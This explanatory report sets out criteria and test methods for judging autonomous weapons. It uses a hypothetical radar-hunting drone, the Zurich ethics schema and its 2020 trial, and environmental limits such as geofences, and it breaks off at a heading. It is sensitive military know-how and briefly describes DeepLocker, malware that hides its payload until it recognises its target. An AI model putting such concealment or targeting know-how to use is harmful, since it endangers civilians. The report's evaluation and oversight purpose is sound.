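# Criteria for evaluating how autonomous weapons behave: environment, bystanders, other machines and software

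## What it means to evaluate a weapon's behaviour

An autonomous weapon is one that, once someone has activated it, can select and engage (attack) targets without further human input. Such weapons are older than modern artificial intelligence. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) include landmines, missiles that home in on radar emissions, and systems that shoot down incoming missiles. Newer examples include drones that search an area and attack whatever their software recognises as a target.

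With most weapons, a person picks out a particular target shortly before the attack, but people make part of that decision much earlier with an autonomous weapon. Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023) point out in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* that the weapon's surroundings partly trigger the use of force, so the people who configure and launch it will not necessarily know what it will strike, where, when or in what circumstances. They can still forecast how it will behave. Evaluating its behaviour means making that forecast, testing it, and judging whether the forecast behaviour is acceptable.

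### Competing definitions

Autonomous weapons have no settled definition, and the choice of definition affects which weapons evaluators examine and what they look for. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, find no universally accepted benchmark for deciding whether a weapon is fully autonomous, and note that researchers generally treat autonomy as a spectrum. The most commonly cited definition comes from a 2023 directive of the US Department of Defense, and the one given above follows it closely. It includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, provided they can attack without the operator doing anything, so human supervision alone does not exempt a weapon from evaluation.

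Other definitions are stricter. Lundgren and Wood recount that British military doctrine in 2017 reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and added that the United Kingdom had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them. The Ministry of Defence has since replaced that document. Under the 2017 definition, a drone that finds and attacks vehicles by itself would not be evaluated as an autonomous weapon.

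In 2022, the philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed another demanding definition. They define an autonomous weapon as an artificial agent that can change its own internal states in pursuit of a goal, and that may also be able to change its own "transition rules", which take it from one state to the next. Lundgren and Wood object that nobody could adequately test a weapon that rewrites its own rules in the field, because the weapon in use would no longer be the weapon that passed the test. A definition that required this ability would make every autonomous weapon unlawful by wording alone. This is a good objection to definitions that require learning in the field, but it only partly applies to Taddeo and Blanchard's, because theirs makes rule-changing optional and any program with a memory can change its internal states. It is better to check whether each weapon's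 software can change after approval than to make such change part of the definition.

Lundgren and Wood's base definition is close to the American one but adds "if properly functioning", so that a weapon with a fault still counts as autonomous. This matters for evaluation because someone also needs to know how a weapon behaves with a broken sensor.

In September 2026 the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which most of the diplomacy takes place, agreed on a non-binding text on autonomous weapons, as The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reported. Lundgren and Wood quote the text's characterisation of a lethal autonomous weapon as, in essence, a system that can find, choose and attack a target without an operator stepping in, and can do so "in a way that results in loss of life". Shortly before adoption,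 the chair of the talks told delegates that what matters is what a system can do, not what it was designed for, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. Lundgren and Wood consider the wording too broad, because debris from a weapon built only to destroy equipment can also kill people. This breadth does little harm in an evaluation of behaviour, because an evaluator should examine falling debris anyway.

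Small differences in wording can still change which weapons the definition covers. During the 2025 talks, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, delegates argued over whether "identify" belonged next to "select" and "engage". On a strict reading, each function added to the list excludes weapons in which a person performs that function. A Greek press report, InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), describes the agreed text as covering "one or more" weapons that can operate together, so a whole group of drones would be evaluated as a single unit. The wording may change again. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that in November 2026 states set up a two-year process to develop an international instrument, though without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

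### A worked example: the radar search

In a hypothetical mission, a small uncrewed aircraft searches an area of 4 square kilometres for military radar vehicles. The area holds 1,000 vehicles, of which 10 are radars and 990 are civilian. An officer approves the mission, marks the boundary on a map and launches the aircraft. It may then attack any vehicle that its software classifies as a radar, and nobody confirms the individual attacks.

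This aircraft is an autonomous weapon under the American definition. It also appears to be one under the United Nations text, because the chair explained that the characterisation includes systems that select their own targets from a class, and "radar vehicles" is a class. He distinguished this from attacking a specific group of targets, such as one formation that the people planning the attack have identified.

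Radar vehicles are a fairly easy example. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) lists military radars, tanks and warships among objects that are military "by nature". Such objects are much less likely to turn out to be civilian at the moment of the strike. The paper contrasts them with a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary passengers. If evaluators cannot foresee how a weapon will treat radar vehicles, they are unlikely to foresee how it will treat buses.

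### Where behaviour arises

Engineers often describe a robot as a machine that senses, computes and acts in a loop, and also communicates. The radar-search aircraft runs this loop many times a second.

A camera, a heat sensor and a radio receiver first turn the surroundings into numbers such as pixel brightness and signal strength. The software then compares those numbers with a target profile, a stored description of measurable features that stands in for "radar vehicle". Programmers may have written the comparison as explicit rules. Artificial intelligence tools may instead derive the behaviour from data, according to *What are LAWS?*, an explainer from the UN's disarmament office, UNODA. If the result is a score, the aircraft might fly on below one level, turn for a second look in a middle band, and attack above a higher level. Motors and control surfaces carry out the chosen action. Meanwhile,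 the aircraft may report its position, receive a recall order or exchange messages with other machines.

The behaviour comes from the whole loop rather than any single part. For example, low sun might catch the wet roof rack of a delivery van. The score rises into the middle band, so the aircraft turns. From the new angle, the rack resembles a folded antenna, so the score rises again and the aircraft attacks. The camera, scoring software and steering all work as built, and laboratory tests of each part alone could find nothing wrong. The error arises because one pass through the loop changes the input to the next. Evaluators therefore need to watch the whole system run in surroundings like those it will meet. Because of this feedback, two flights that start almost identically can also end differently.

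### Separating behaviour from everything else

In 2017, researchers at the University of Zurich published a schema that lists such matters under "behavioral characteristics", separately from how the weapon is built, who operates it and where it is sent. For the radar-search aircraft, wingspan and warhead weight are part of the build, the officer's training and workload fall under the operator, and a commander's choice to send it over farmland or a town falls under place. Behaviour is what the aircraft does once it is there, including whether it turns back at the boundary, what it attacks, and how it reacts when a person or another aircraft comes near.

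The categories affect each other. A weak battery is part of the build, but it changes what the aircraft does in its last five minutes. Where the aircraft operates matters even more. An aircraft that mistakes a fixed share of civilian vehicles for radars will make more wrong attacks in a crowded district than on an empty plain, even though the aircraft is the same.

Evaluators usually write down the conditions of use and judge a weapon's behaviour only within them. The claim that an aircraft "identifies radars reliably" is too vague to test, but a test team can check whether it identifies three specified types of radar vehicle by day, over open ground, in winds below 10 metres per second. If a commander later wants to fly the aircraft at night, the earlier results are not enough to show that it will identify those vehicles reliably.

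### From criterion to evidence

A behavioural criterion is a requirement on what the system does in its surroundings, such as "The aircraft must not attack civilian vehicles." No finite number of trials can prove that such an attack will never happen. Evaluators therefore need a measure, which is an observable quantity that stands in for the criterion, such as the number of false alarms per thousand civilian vehicles. They also need a threshold, which is the value of that measure that counts as a pass. A hypothetical threshold is one false alarm per thousand vehicles. Evidence is whatever supports the claim that the aircraft meets the threshold, such as flight trials, simulations, analysis of the software, or records from earlier use.

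Showing that a false-alarm rate is low enough takes many trials. If testers fly the aircraft past 100 civilian vehicles and its true rate is ten per thousand, ten times the threshold, there is still about a 37 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that it will raise no false alarm. To rule out a rate above one per thousand with 95 per cent confidence, the testers would need about 3,000 vehicles in a row without a false alarm, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. This calculation assumes that the vehicles are independent samples of what the aircraft will meet in use, so 3,000 passes over the same car park would not be enough.

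The measure may also be a poor stand-in for the criterion. An aircraft that never attacks anything has a perfect false-alarm record, so evaluators have to count missed radars as well. Neither count measures the danger to a pedestrian standing beside a real radar. More testing cannot set the thresholds. It can show that the rate of wrong attacks is two per thousand, but whether that rate is tolerable is a judgement about harm and military need.

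### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether a system meets its written specification, from validation, which checks whether it is fit for the real task.

Suppose the specification requires the software to recognise 95 per cent of the radar vehicles in a stored set of photographs. The software recognises 97 per cent, so it passes verification. But the photographs show radars with their antennas raised, while crews in the search area fold the antennas down and cover the vehicles with nets. The software misses most of these vehicles, so it fails validation, and the fault lies in the specification. An aircraft can also fail verification because of a delay that may make no practical difference, such as taking 2.1 seconds to respond to a recall order when the specification requires a response within 2.

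Validation is generally harder than verification because testers must predict what the task will be like, in a place they may never have seen, against an opponent who is trying to make their prediction wrong. For verification, they already have the specification and the machine in front of them. A national weapons review, the legal check that many states must carry out on a new weapon, needs results from both.

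### Three legal rules behind the criteria

Several behavioural criteria come from international humanitarian law, which governs how parties fight. Bruun and colleagues set out its main rules as they appear in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions and in customary law.

Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. It also protects fighters who are out of action because they are wounded, sick or surrendering.

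Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule applies even when the target is a genuine radar, so an evaluator has to examine what happens around the target as well as whether the software identified it correctly.

The principle of precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, and to choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. An attack must also stop if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

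These duties fall on people. The officer who launches the aircraft, rather than the aircraft itself, complies with the rule of distinction, and she can do so only if she can reasonably foresee and limit what it will do. Behavioural criteria translate the law into properties of a machine that give her reason to believe she can.

Experts disagree about how far the translation can go. The law forbids attacks that are not directed at a "specific military objective". Bruun and colleagues report that some experts accept a class of targets as specific enough, while others insist that an autonomous weapon must be directed at one particular target. If the stricter reading is right, the radar search is unlawful as designed, however low its false-alarm rate.

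The text that states agreed in September 2026 gives evaluators less basis for judging a weapon's behaviour than its drafts did. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final version no longer refers to predictability and reliability. The chair says in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that it still requires that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances.

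### What an evaluator would ask

Before anyone approved the radar-search aircraft, an evaluator would want answers to at least these questions:

- Does the aircraft stay inside its 4 square kilometres in a strong wind, or when it loses satellite navigation?
- How do rain, dust, dusk and camouflage nets affect what the software recognises?
- How many of the 10 radars does it find, and how many of the 990 civilian vehicles does it mistake for radars?
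- What happens if someone walks up to a radar after the aircraft has begun its attack?
- Can it detect that a radar crew is surrendering, or that an ambulance has parked alongside?
- If several of these aircraft share the area, could they collide, or all attack the same vehicle?
- Does it carry on, circle or return when the radio link fails?
- Could an opponent draw it onto a civilian vehicle with a decoy or a false signal?
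- Can its software change after approval, through an update or through learning?
- How closely do the simulations resemble the place where it will fly?
- How well can the officer foresee, before launch, what it will attack?
- Who decides how many false alarms are too many, and who can refuse approval?

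## The Zurich schema and its traffic-light ratings

*An Evaluation Schema for the Ethical Use of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Christen, Burri and colleagues, 2017) lists 37 criteria for judging autonomous robots that armed forces, police or rescue services might buy. Markus Christen and Raphael Salvi of the University of Zurich developed the schema with Thomas Burri, a professor of international law; Joseph Chapa, a US Air Force officer in a philosophy department; and the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and John Sullins. They drew on the research literature, 21 interviews with experts and a two-day workshop.

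Armasuisse Science and Technology, the technology centre of the Swiss defence department, funded the work. The aims included helping procurement staff spot ethically problematic systems early, before they harmed the buyer's reputation or required a costly assessment, and contributing to the international talks on autonomous weapons. The schema covers unarmed machines such as rescue robots as well as weapons, so some of its criteria seem odd when applied to weapons.

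### Deciding which criteria apply

An evaluator works through three steps. The first is to decide whether the system is a robot with enough autonomy to fall within the schema. Even rudimentary sensing, computing, acting and communicating are enough to make it a robot. The evaluator then scores its autonomy as low, medium or high on five dimensions:

- autarchy, which is the capacity to keep running without outside sources of energy
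- independence from human control
- interaction with the environment
- learning from data or past experience
- mobility

A system falls outside the schema if it scores low on all five, but one high score is enough to include it. Evaluators judge anything in between case by case, and apply the schema if in doubt. The radar-search aircraft would probably score high on independence, because it flies most of its mission without human input. That score would be enough to include it, despite its small battery and fixed software.

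Christen and colleagues exclude standard landmines from their schema, though Lundgren and Wood count them as autonomous weapons. They argue that a mine makes only a simple automated response, and that a person makes the important decision of where to put it. The first reason is better, because the second would also exclude the radar-search aircraft, since an officer decides where to send it. They also warn that a system outside the schema is not necessarily ethically safe.

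In the second step, the evaluator asks four questions to decide whether the designers intended the system to do harm. Does it carry a kinetic weapon, or could someone easily add one? Does it have a device that can damage people's senses or nervous system? Did its designers set out to terrify people? Can it destroy in some other way, for example with microwaves or a powerful laser? If all four answers are no, only criteria set A applies. Under the main instructions, any other result adds set B, although the summary table leaves unclear answers to case-by-case judgement.

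A guard robot counts as designed to harm even if it uses force only after an intruder ignores several warnings. Misuse matters at this step only if it is reasonably foreseeable, so a rescue robot that someone uses to carry a bomb does not count as designed to harm.

The third step is to rate the system against the criteria. Set A has 29 criteria and applies to every system. Set B adds eight for systems designed to harm, so a weapon is rated against all 37.

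### The five groups of criteria

Christen and colleagues sort the criteria into five groups and forecast how hard it will be to apply each group credibly and reliably.

| Group | Criteria in set A | Criteria in set B | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical characteristics | 2 | 1 | Relatively easy |
| Behavioural characteristics | 11 | 3 | More difficult, especially if the software learns |
| Interaction with the operator | 7 | 1 | Comparatively easy |
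| Deployment conditions | 4 | 2 | More difficult |
| Other | 5 | 1 | None given |

Physical criteria should be easy to assess because an evaluator can, for instance, see whether a rotor has a guard. The operator criteria mostly concern standard conditions that any product on the market must meet. Deployment criteria are harder to assess because the places and situations of use vary so much.

This forecast puts 20 of the 37 criteria for a weapon in the two difficult groups. It is only an expectation, though, and each group contains very different tasks. Among the behavioural criteria, for example, evaluators can quickly find out whether a machine has a behaviour recorder, but need far more work to find out whether it tells lawful targets from unlawful ones. The full list of behavioural criteria follows.

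| Behavioural criterion | Set | What the evaluator wants to know |
|---|---|---|
| Autarchy | A | How long can it run without people supplying energy? |
| Behaviour recorder | A | Does it store enough data to reconstruct an incident? |
| Deception | A | If it deceives the people it deals with, is this controlled and justified? |
| Dilemma behaviour | A | Does it have a defensible procedure when every option does harm? |
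| General safety feature testing | A | Do critical safety features work on delivery, and can users retest them? |
| Predictability | A | Can people predict its behaviour within its intended use? |
| Public information | A | Do people who may meet it know what it does? |
| Respectful behaviour | A | Does it avoid conduct that people find inappropriate? |
| Responsibility attribution | A | Can someone establish afterwards who was responsible? |
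| Robot-user interface | A | Can the people it is there to deal with, such as disaster victims, understand it? |
| Safeguards against interaction partner errors | A | Does it respond safely when those people make mistakes? |
| Constraining the system in time and space | B | Can users confine it to an area and a period? |
| Lawfulness of behaviour more generally | B | Do people control every judgement about proportionality? |
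| Targeting | B | Does it separate lawful from unlawful targets reliably, transparently and controllably? |

Four of the set A criteria would probably not apply to the radar-search aircraft: deception, respectful behaviour, the robot-user interface and safeguards against partner errors. These criteria suit a robot that has to approach someone trapped under rubble. The set B criteria are closer to what a weapons evaluator needs, and two of them correspond to the legal rules of proportionality and distinction.

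The groups do not match their definitions well. Christen and colleagues define the behavioural group by how a robot interacts with its environment, with people other than its operators, with objects and with other robots, but they put several criteria on these matters under deployment conditions. "Environmental effects" covers harm to nature and wildlife, "non-trained humans in operation environment" covers the people a system may encounter, and "emergent properties" covers unexpected effects when systems interact. As a result, the behavioural group has no criterion devoted to other robots. Criteria about software are also scattered, with access to training data under the operator and resistance to hacking under "other". Public information is in the behavioural group, although it concerns what people know about a machine, not what it does.

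This does not change any individual rating, and the schema allows for some overlap. The arrangement also makes some sense, because a commander's choice of location affects how many untrained people the system will meet. But if one team took the behavioural list and another took deployment, each might assume the other was examining what the aircraft does when a pedestrian approaches. It is safer to group the criteria by subject, whatever heading they come under.

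### Colours and weights

The evaluator gives each criterion one of four ratings:

- **Green:** the system fulfils the criterion reliably enough, given how hard the criterion is to measure.
- **Amber:** there is considerable doubt that the system fulfils it, or too much uncertainty for a credible rating.
- **Red:** the system fails the criterion, or fulfils it too unreliably.
- **Grey:** the criterion does not apply, so it drops out of the overall assessment.

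A weapon that users can confine to an area but not to a period rates amber for constraints in time and space. Ratings can change, because a system can earn green by passing a test in the best simulation now available, and a better simulation may later give a different result.

An aircraft can rate amber either because it did poorly in trials or because nobody has tested it enough. A buyer would want to know which, because an aircraft that did poorly may need a new design, while an undertested one needs more trials. Under some criteria, missing tests lead to a harsher rating. For emergent properties, a system rates red if nobody has tested it alongside other systems in a simulated operational environment. Evaluators would therefore need to write down the reason for each rating, since the colour alone does not show whether they found a fault or lacked test results.

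The colour descriptions also contain hardly any numbers. For example, targeting gets a green rating if reliability, transparency and control are "sufficient", so the evaluator still has to set the threshold.

Each criterion also receives a low, medium or high weight, depending on how relevant it is to the system. Physical safeguards weigh more for a machine with many moving parts, and targeting weighs very heavily for any system that can target. However, the totals at the end of the schema count only the colours, so a red for targeting adds no more than a red for appearance.

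Christen and colleagues intend the ratings to show how much "justificatory pressure" there is on anyone who wants to use a system. The more ambers and reds the system gets, the stronger the justification must be, but no number of reds rules it out. Christen and colleagues leave it to others to provide that justification and to weigh ethical concerns against cost, law and technology.

A veto would also fit badly with some of the criteria. A land weapon rates red for "type of war theatre", because civilians are likely to be nearby and software has great difficulty telling them from combatants. A lethal weapon can rate no better than amber for "degree of lethality". If one red ruled out a system, the schema would rule out every autonomous land weapon, however well it performed.

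The schema only supplements a weapons review under Article 36, which must reach a clear answer on whether international law would prohibit the weapon in some or all circumstances. A weapon with a single red rating, for targeting, could still be unlawful. The lack of a cut-off is reasonable in a tool for raising questions, but it gives little help to an official who must choose between two aircraft with different patterns of red ratings. *REBAR* (2026), a test framework for autonomous systems, instead computes a readiness level from operating metrics.

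### The 2020 trial

In July 2020 Burri and Daniel Trusilo, both of the University of St. Gallen, tried the schema on four real machines. Trusilo and Burri (2021) describe the trial in *The Ethical Assessment of Autonomous Systems in Practice*. The machines were taking part in ARCHE, a Swiss exercise for disaster-relief robots, which ran from 29 June to 3 July according to NCCR Robotics' *ARCHE 2020*. The site reproduced collapsed buildings, fires, floods and uneven ground. The four machines were:

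- ANYmal, a four-legged robot that explores underground spaces
- Mobula, a fixed-wing drone that intercepts other drones with a net gun
- Armano, a 13-tonne excavator that digs trenches and builds walls
- RAD Copter, a quadcopter that searches enclosed structures for radioactive material

Trusilo and Burri watched the machines, then interviewed each team leader in depth, guided by the schema's core questions. They applied the schema with the team leaders, so the ratings depended heavily on what the developers knew and were willing to disclose. The schema calls for extensive testing of predictability and targeting, which an interview cannot replace. One round of ratings also cannot show whether a second team of evaluators would have chosen the same colours.

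All four machines counted as robots, and each scored high on at least one dimension of autonomy. Only Mobula triggered set B, because of its net gun. A drone with a net therefore faces more criteria than a 13-tonne excavator, which seems odd. Trusilo and Burri recognise this problem and suggest that it may be worth evaluating all the criteria in every case, because any of the other three machines could hurt people if misused. This would add little work, since evaluators can give a grey rating to criteria that do not apply.

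They discuss ANYmal in most detail. It belonged to a group of walking and flying robots called CERBERUS, which won the $2 million first prize in an underground search competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in September 2021. ANYmal can explore for about an hour without human input before it has to recharge. It can learn from experience during training, but does not learn during operation.

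Neither ANYmal's developers nor the other three teams had considered their robots' appearance or cybersecurity. ANYmal's wireless link had no encryption because its team thought hacking was unlikely at a competition. Appearance didn't matter much there either, but it could matter to someone lying in near-darkness under rubble who has never seen a robot. Emergent properties were also a concern, because the CERBERUS robots merge their data and search together.

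Dual use received an amber rating and a medium weight. The team had not addressed it, but ANYmal's design did not make weapons easy to add. Misuse prevention, also given a medium weight, was rated red because nothing in the design would stop soldiers from using the robot to search tunnels for enemy fighters.

None of these five concerns comes from the behavioural group. Emergent properties, the concern most plainly about behaviour, comes under deployment conditions. The discussion of ANYmal therefore provides little evidence for or against the forecast that behavioural criteria are hard to determine. The trial provides even less evidence about weapons like the radar-search aircraft, because the only machine assessed against the targeting criterion catches drones.

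### Problems that the trial exposed

All four machines were early prototypes, so their ratings could go out of date with the next design change. The teams said they would deal with matters such as cybersecurity later. The law requires a review of weapons before they are used and again after they are modified. Trusilo and Burri point out that there is no set time for an ethical evaluation of a system that is not a weapon.

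Early evaluation gives developers a chance to change the design. The developers in the trial knew little about the policy debate and were counting on governments to set limits. Trusilo and Burri came to think that raising developers' awareness might be the trial's most important benefit, though perhaps not a measurable one. That awareness is useful to a design team, but a ministry buying a weapon needs evidence about the weapon.

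Deciding what to evaluate was also hard. A robot is an assembly of sensors, processors and motors, and users can change the parts. If someone fits a remotely operated gun to a drone that flies itself, the ethical issues change even though the autonomous functions stay the same. Some of the robot's software may also run on a computer elsewhere.

Swarms are even harder to rate because a single colour for predictability cannot describe both the individual drones and the swarm. A post in the *Responsible AI Symposium*, a series from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US Military Academy, explains that individual drones can become less predictable while the swarm as a whole becomes more reliable.

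Trusilo and Burri found that the critical challenge was access, because developers of advanced security systems are reluctant to show them to outsiders. The researchers spent a lot of time and energy getting to see any. Access was probably easier at ARCHE than in most settings, because armasuisse had funded the schema, partly funded the trial and helps run the exercise. Armasuisse still holds the event, and Martin and Häfeli (2026) report in *ARCHE 2026* that about 160 people took part in the ninth edition in June. Makers of secret weapons have less reason to cooperate with academics, although a ministry can make access a condition of purchase.

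The weights also need refining. They express how relevant a criterion is, and Trusilo and Burri want to explore adding the probability that a property will lead to harm. This would bring the schema closer to standard risk matrices, which combine severity with probability. Probability matters for ANYmal's unencrypted link, for example, because a hacker might have used it to do serious damage but was unlikely to be at the competition.

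The 2017 schema already includes likelihood in some weights. Misuse prevention weighs more if misuse is likely, whereas the weight of physical safeguards depends only on moving parts and their energy. A separate entry for probability would make the treatment of likelihood consistent, though evaluators would struggle to fill it in for a new weapon with no record of use.

### Systems that exist only as software

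The 2017 schema leaves out software that acts only within computer networks. Trusilo and Burri sketch an extension in a chapter of Liivoja and Väljataga's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (2021). One of their examples is DeepLocker, malware that IBM researchers demonstrated in 2018. It seems harmless and releases its malicious code only after it identifies its intended target using facial recognition, voice recognition and location.

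Two of the five dimensions of autonomy do not apply to software. Autarchy is meaningless because software needs no energy supply beyond that of the computers it runs on. Software also cannot move physically, although it can spread through a network. The remaining dimensions are independence from human control, interaction with the environment and learning, though a system can qualify as autonomous without being able to learn. Trusilo and Burri take independence to mean that a person sets the goal and the software handles the lower-level steps. A photo editor that removes red eyes at a click does not qualify as autonomous.

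Harm also has to be defined more broadly, because software can injure people by disabling something they depend on. In March 2020, a cyberattack on Brno University Hospital in the Czech Republic shut down all its computers and led it to postpone surgeries. Trusilo and Burri would apply the set B criteria whenever running a program may indirectly lead to harm.

They expect most of the criteria to carry over, and emergent properties needs no change at all. Appearance, physical safeguards and environmental effects drop out. Several others need new wording:

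- **Degree of lethality** can no longer depend on physical weapons, since malware could make a self-driving car accelerate into pedestrians.
- **Constraining the system in time and space** needs a different idea of a boundary.
- **Responsibility attribution** becomes harder because code can copy itself or hide inside an innocent program. The chapter treats this as an operator criterion, although the 2017 schema lists it as behavioural.
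- **Targeting** becomes harder to test because automated responses can set each other off faster than a person can stop them.

The extension is still a proposal and has not been tried on real software. Trusilo and Burri are more cautious in their November 2021 article on the ARCHE trial, where they write that the tool does not transfer easily to pure software or to systems made up of other systems. This is also a problem for physical weapons, because a program on a distant server could direct a swarm of drones along with its supplies and surveillance, and an evaluator could rate every drone green without examining that program.

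## Behaviour toward the physical environment

Fog, wind and dry grass can change what an autonomous weapon does and how much damage its mistakes cause. An evaluator has to find out whether the weapon works in the conditions it will meet, whether it can detect when it is outside those conditions, and how it affects the place where it operates. Bruun and colleagues report that states and experts seem to agree that users need at least some knowledge of how a weapon will interact with its environment, because without it they cannot judge whether an attack will be lawful.

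### Writing down the conditions of use

Stated conditions of use only help if someone can check them on the day. "Good weather" leaves the officer guessing, whereas she can measure visibility. A hypothetical approval of the radar-search aircraft for clear daylight might look like this:

| Condition | Approved range |
|---|---|
| Terrain | Open farmland with gentle slopes |
| Light | Sun at least 15 degrees above the horizon |
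| Weather | Visibility of at least 5 km, no rain, wind below 10 metres per second |
| Clutter | No more than 300 vehicles per square kilometre |
| Satellite navigation | Working at launch; if it fails, the aircraft may navigate by matching the ground below to a stored map |
| Enemy interference | No known decoys in the area |

The minimum sun angle guards against errors like the one with the delivery van's roof rack. The last row is the weakest, because the opponent controls it and the officer may not know about the decoys.

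The *Certificate of Waiver* issued by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, to the US weapons company Anduril sets binding conditions, though for flight safety rather than attacks. It allows the company to fly small drones above 400 feet when they are not near a structure, and prohibits any flight under the certificate that departs from its provisions. Height and distance are easy to measure, so a breach is fairly easy to establish.

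Enemy interference can make earlier test results poor predictors of performance. Chomsky reports in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* that Anduril says its Altius and Ghost drones struggled early in the war in Ukraine. Electronic warfare there left many drones with hit rates of 10 to 15 per cent. Anduril says it then substantially redesigned Ghost and that the new version met performance standards in Ukraine and in US government tests.

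### Measuring coverage

Each extra condition multiplies the number of combinations to test. Suppose an army wants to use the radar-search aircraft in three kinds of terrain, three levels of light, four kinds of weather and three levels of clutter, with and without satellite navigation, and with and without interference. That makes 432 combinations. The simplest measure of coverage is the share of these combinations that testers have tried.

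Engineers often test only enough combinations to cover every pair of values, such as fog with dusk. There are 119 pairs here, and each flight covers 15 of them, so a dozen or so well-chosen flights could be enough. However, these flights can miss failures that need three conditions at once. A single flight also provides little information about error rates. Checking the false-alarm rate separately in every combination, at about 3,000 civilian vehicles each, would take 1.3 million vehicles. Simulation can provide some of the missing data if it reproduces the weather well enough.

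Coverage should also reflect how often each combination will occur. Testers could try 95 per cent of the combinations and still miss the one in which the aircraft will spend half its time. Total flying time has a similar weakness. Anduril says that 13 US Army units flew its Ghost X drone for more than 1,200 hours in a year. This is useful evidence of reliability, but many of those hours could have been flown in fine weather.

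### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

An aircraft can check some conditions directly, for example by measuring the light or working out the wind from its own drift. For others, its software can compare incoming images with images from tested conditions and score how unusual the new ones are. If the score passes a set level, the aircraft treats the conditions as unfamiliar.

Such a detector can miss a departure, leaving the aircraft searching outside its approved conditions, or it can trigger a needless abort of a mission the aircraft could have handled. Making the detector more sensitive reduces missed departures but causes more needless aborts.

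Suppose 10 missions in every 100 run into fog. A detector that catches 90 per cent of the foggy missions and wrongly aborts 5 per cent of the clear ones would miss one foggy mission and abort four or five clear ones. A more sensitive setting might catch 99 per cent of the foggy missions but wrongly abort 30 per cent of the clear ones. With 27 clear missions aborted, officers might well switch the detector off.

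Error rates for a single check can be misleading. If an aircraft checks once a second and reacts wrongly once in a thousand checks, it has an 83 per cent chance of at least one needless abort in a 30-minute flight, assuming the checks are independent. Designers could require ten alarms in a row before the aircraft reacts, but at 20 metres per second it would fly another 200 metres in that time.

The software may also read an unusual image correctly and misread a familiar-looking one. Snow on a roof might look very unfamiliar and cause no trouble, while a thin haze that looks familiar could hide a folded antenna. This matters especially for learned components, which can give wrong answers with high confidence on images unlike their training data. Testers therefore need to check how well the aircraft recognises targets when the detector raises no alarm. They also need to fly it unarmed outside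 its approved conditions, because they cannot otherwise count how often the detector misses a departure from those conditions.

### Stopping, returning or asking for help

A weapon that detects unfamiliar conditions needs a fallback. Christen and colleagues mention asking the operator for help and returning to base, but only as features of a system with high independence from human control. None of their 37 criteria directly covers whether a weapon detects that it has left its approved conditions. The closest is dilemma behaviour, under which they rate a system amber if it stops or withdraws completely when every option does harm, because doing nothing may be worse than an imperfect choice.

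Each fallback has its own requirements. Asking for help requires a working radio link and an operator with time to answer. Returning requires power and a known position. Stopping requires somewhere safe to stop. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, and a ground vehicle can usually brake but may end up in the path of an ambulance.

Boats can stop, but stopping can be dangerous. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, which summarises The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025), reports that in May 2025 more than a dozen drone boats running Lattice, Anduril's command and control software, automatically went idle after failing to follow their instructions. Sherwood News adds that the shutdown happened during a US Navy test and created a hazard for other vessels. Anduril said that a software fault caused the shutdown, that several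 boats had to be towed to shore, and that it fixed the fault before testing resumed.

Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, objected to the WSJ's coverage. TBPN Digest's *Anduril pushes back on WSJ 'we fail a lot' hit piece* (2025) summarises his view that a boat had correctly stopped after receiving a faulty command. He may be right, but boats that behaved as designed could still have endangered other vessels. Evaluators should therefore test what happens after a boat stops, such as how far it drifts and whether other crews can see and avoid it.

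Destroying the weapon in flight is the most drastic fallback. The US Air Force did this in 2023 to an unarmed intercontinental missile, which was not an autonomous weapon, when a test launch from California went wrong (Associated Press, *Air Force terminates missile test flight due to anomaly*, 2023). The debris falls to the surface, so this fallback needs empty ground or water underneath.

### Limits in time and space

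International humanitarian law prohibits attacks with weapons whose effects the user cannot limit as the law requires. One way to meet this requirement is to limit where and when a weapon can attack, although this does not control the size of the blast.

A geofence is a boundary stored in the weapon's navigation software. The software repeatedly compares the weapon's estimated position with the boundary and turns the weapon back before it crosses. Suppose the radar-search aircraft needs up to 200 metres to react and turn in a strong wind, and its position estimate may be wrong by 100 metres. It then needs a safety margin of 300 metres inside the boundary, where it must start turning. In a square search area with sides of 2 kilometres, this leaves an inner square 1.4 kilometres across, which covers slightly less than half of the approved ground. A commander may be tempted to reduce the margin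 or draw a bigger square.

The boundary also has to apply to the attack, because an aircraft could stay inside while its warhead hits a vehicle outside. Evaluators should record the point of impact as well as the flight path.

Time limits matter because the information used to approve an attack goes out of date. For example, farmers may return to a field an hour after an officer last checked it. A timer can end the weapon's permission to attack, and self-deactivation can then make the warhead unable to explode. Battery life is a less dependable limit because it varies with temperature and wind, and the explosive may remain dangerous after the motor stops.

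Testers can measure boundary breaches by counting them per hundred flights and recording how far outside the weapon went, how long it stayed there and whether it could still attack. They need their own tracking equipment, because if the aircraft's navigation is wrong, its log may show it inside the boundary while it is over a village beyond it. If 300 independent flights produced no breach, testers could be 95 per cent confident only that the breach rate was below about 1 per cent.

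### The radar search in fog

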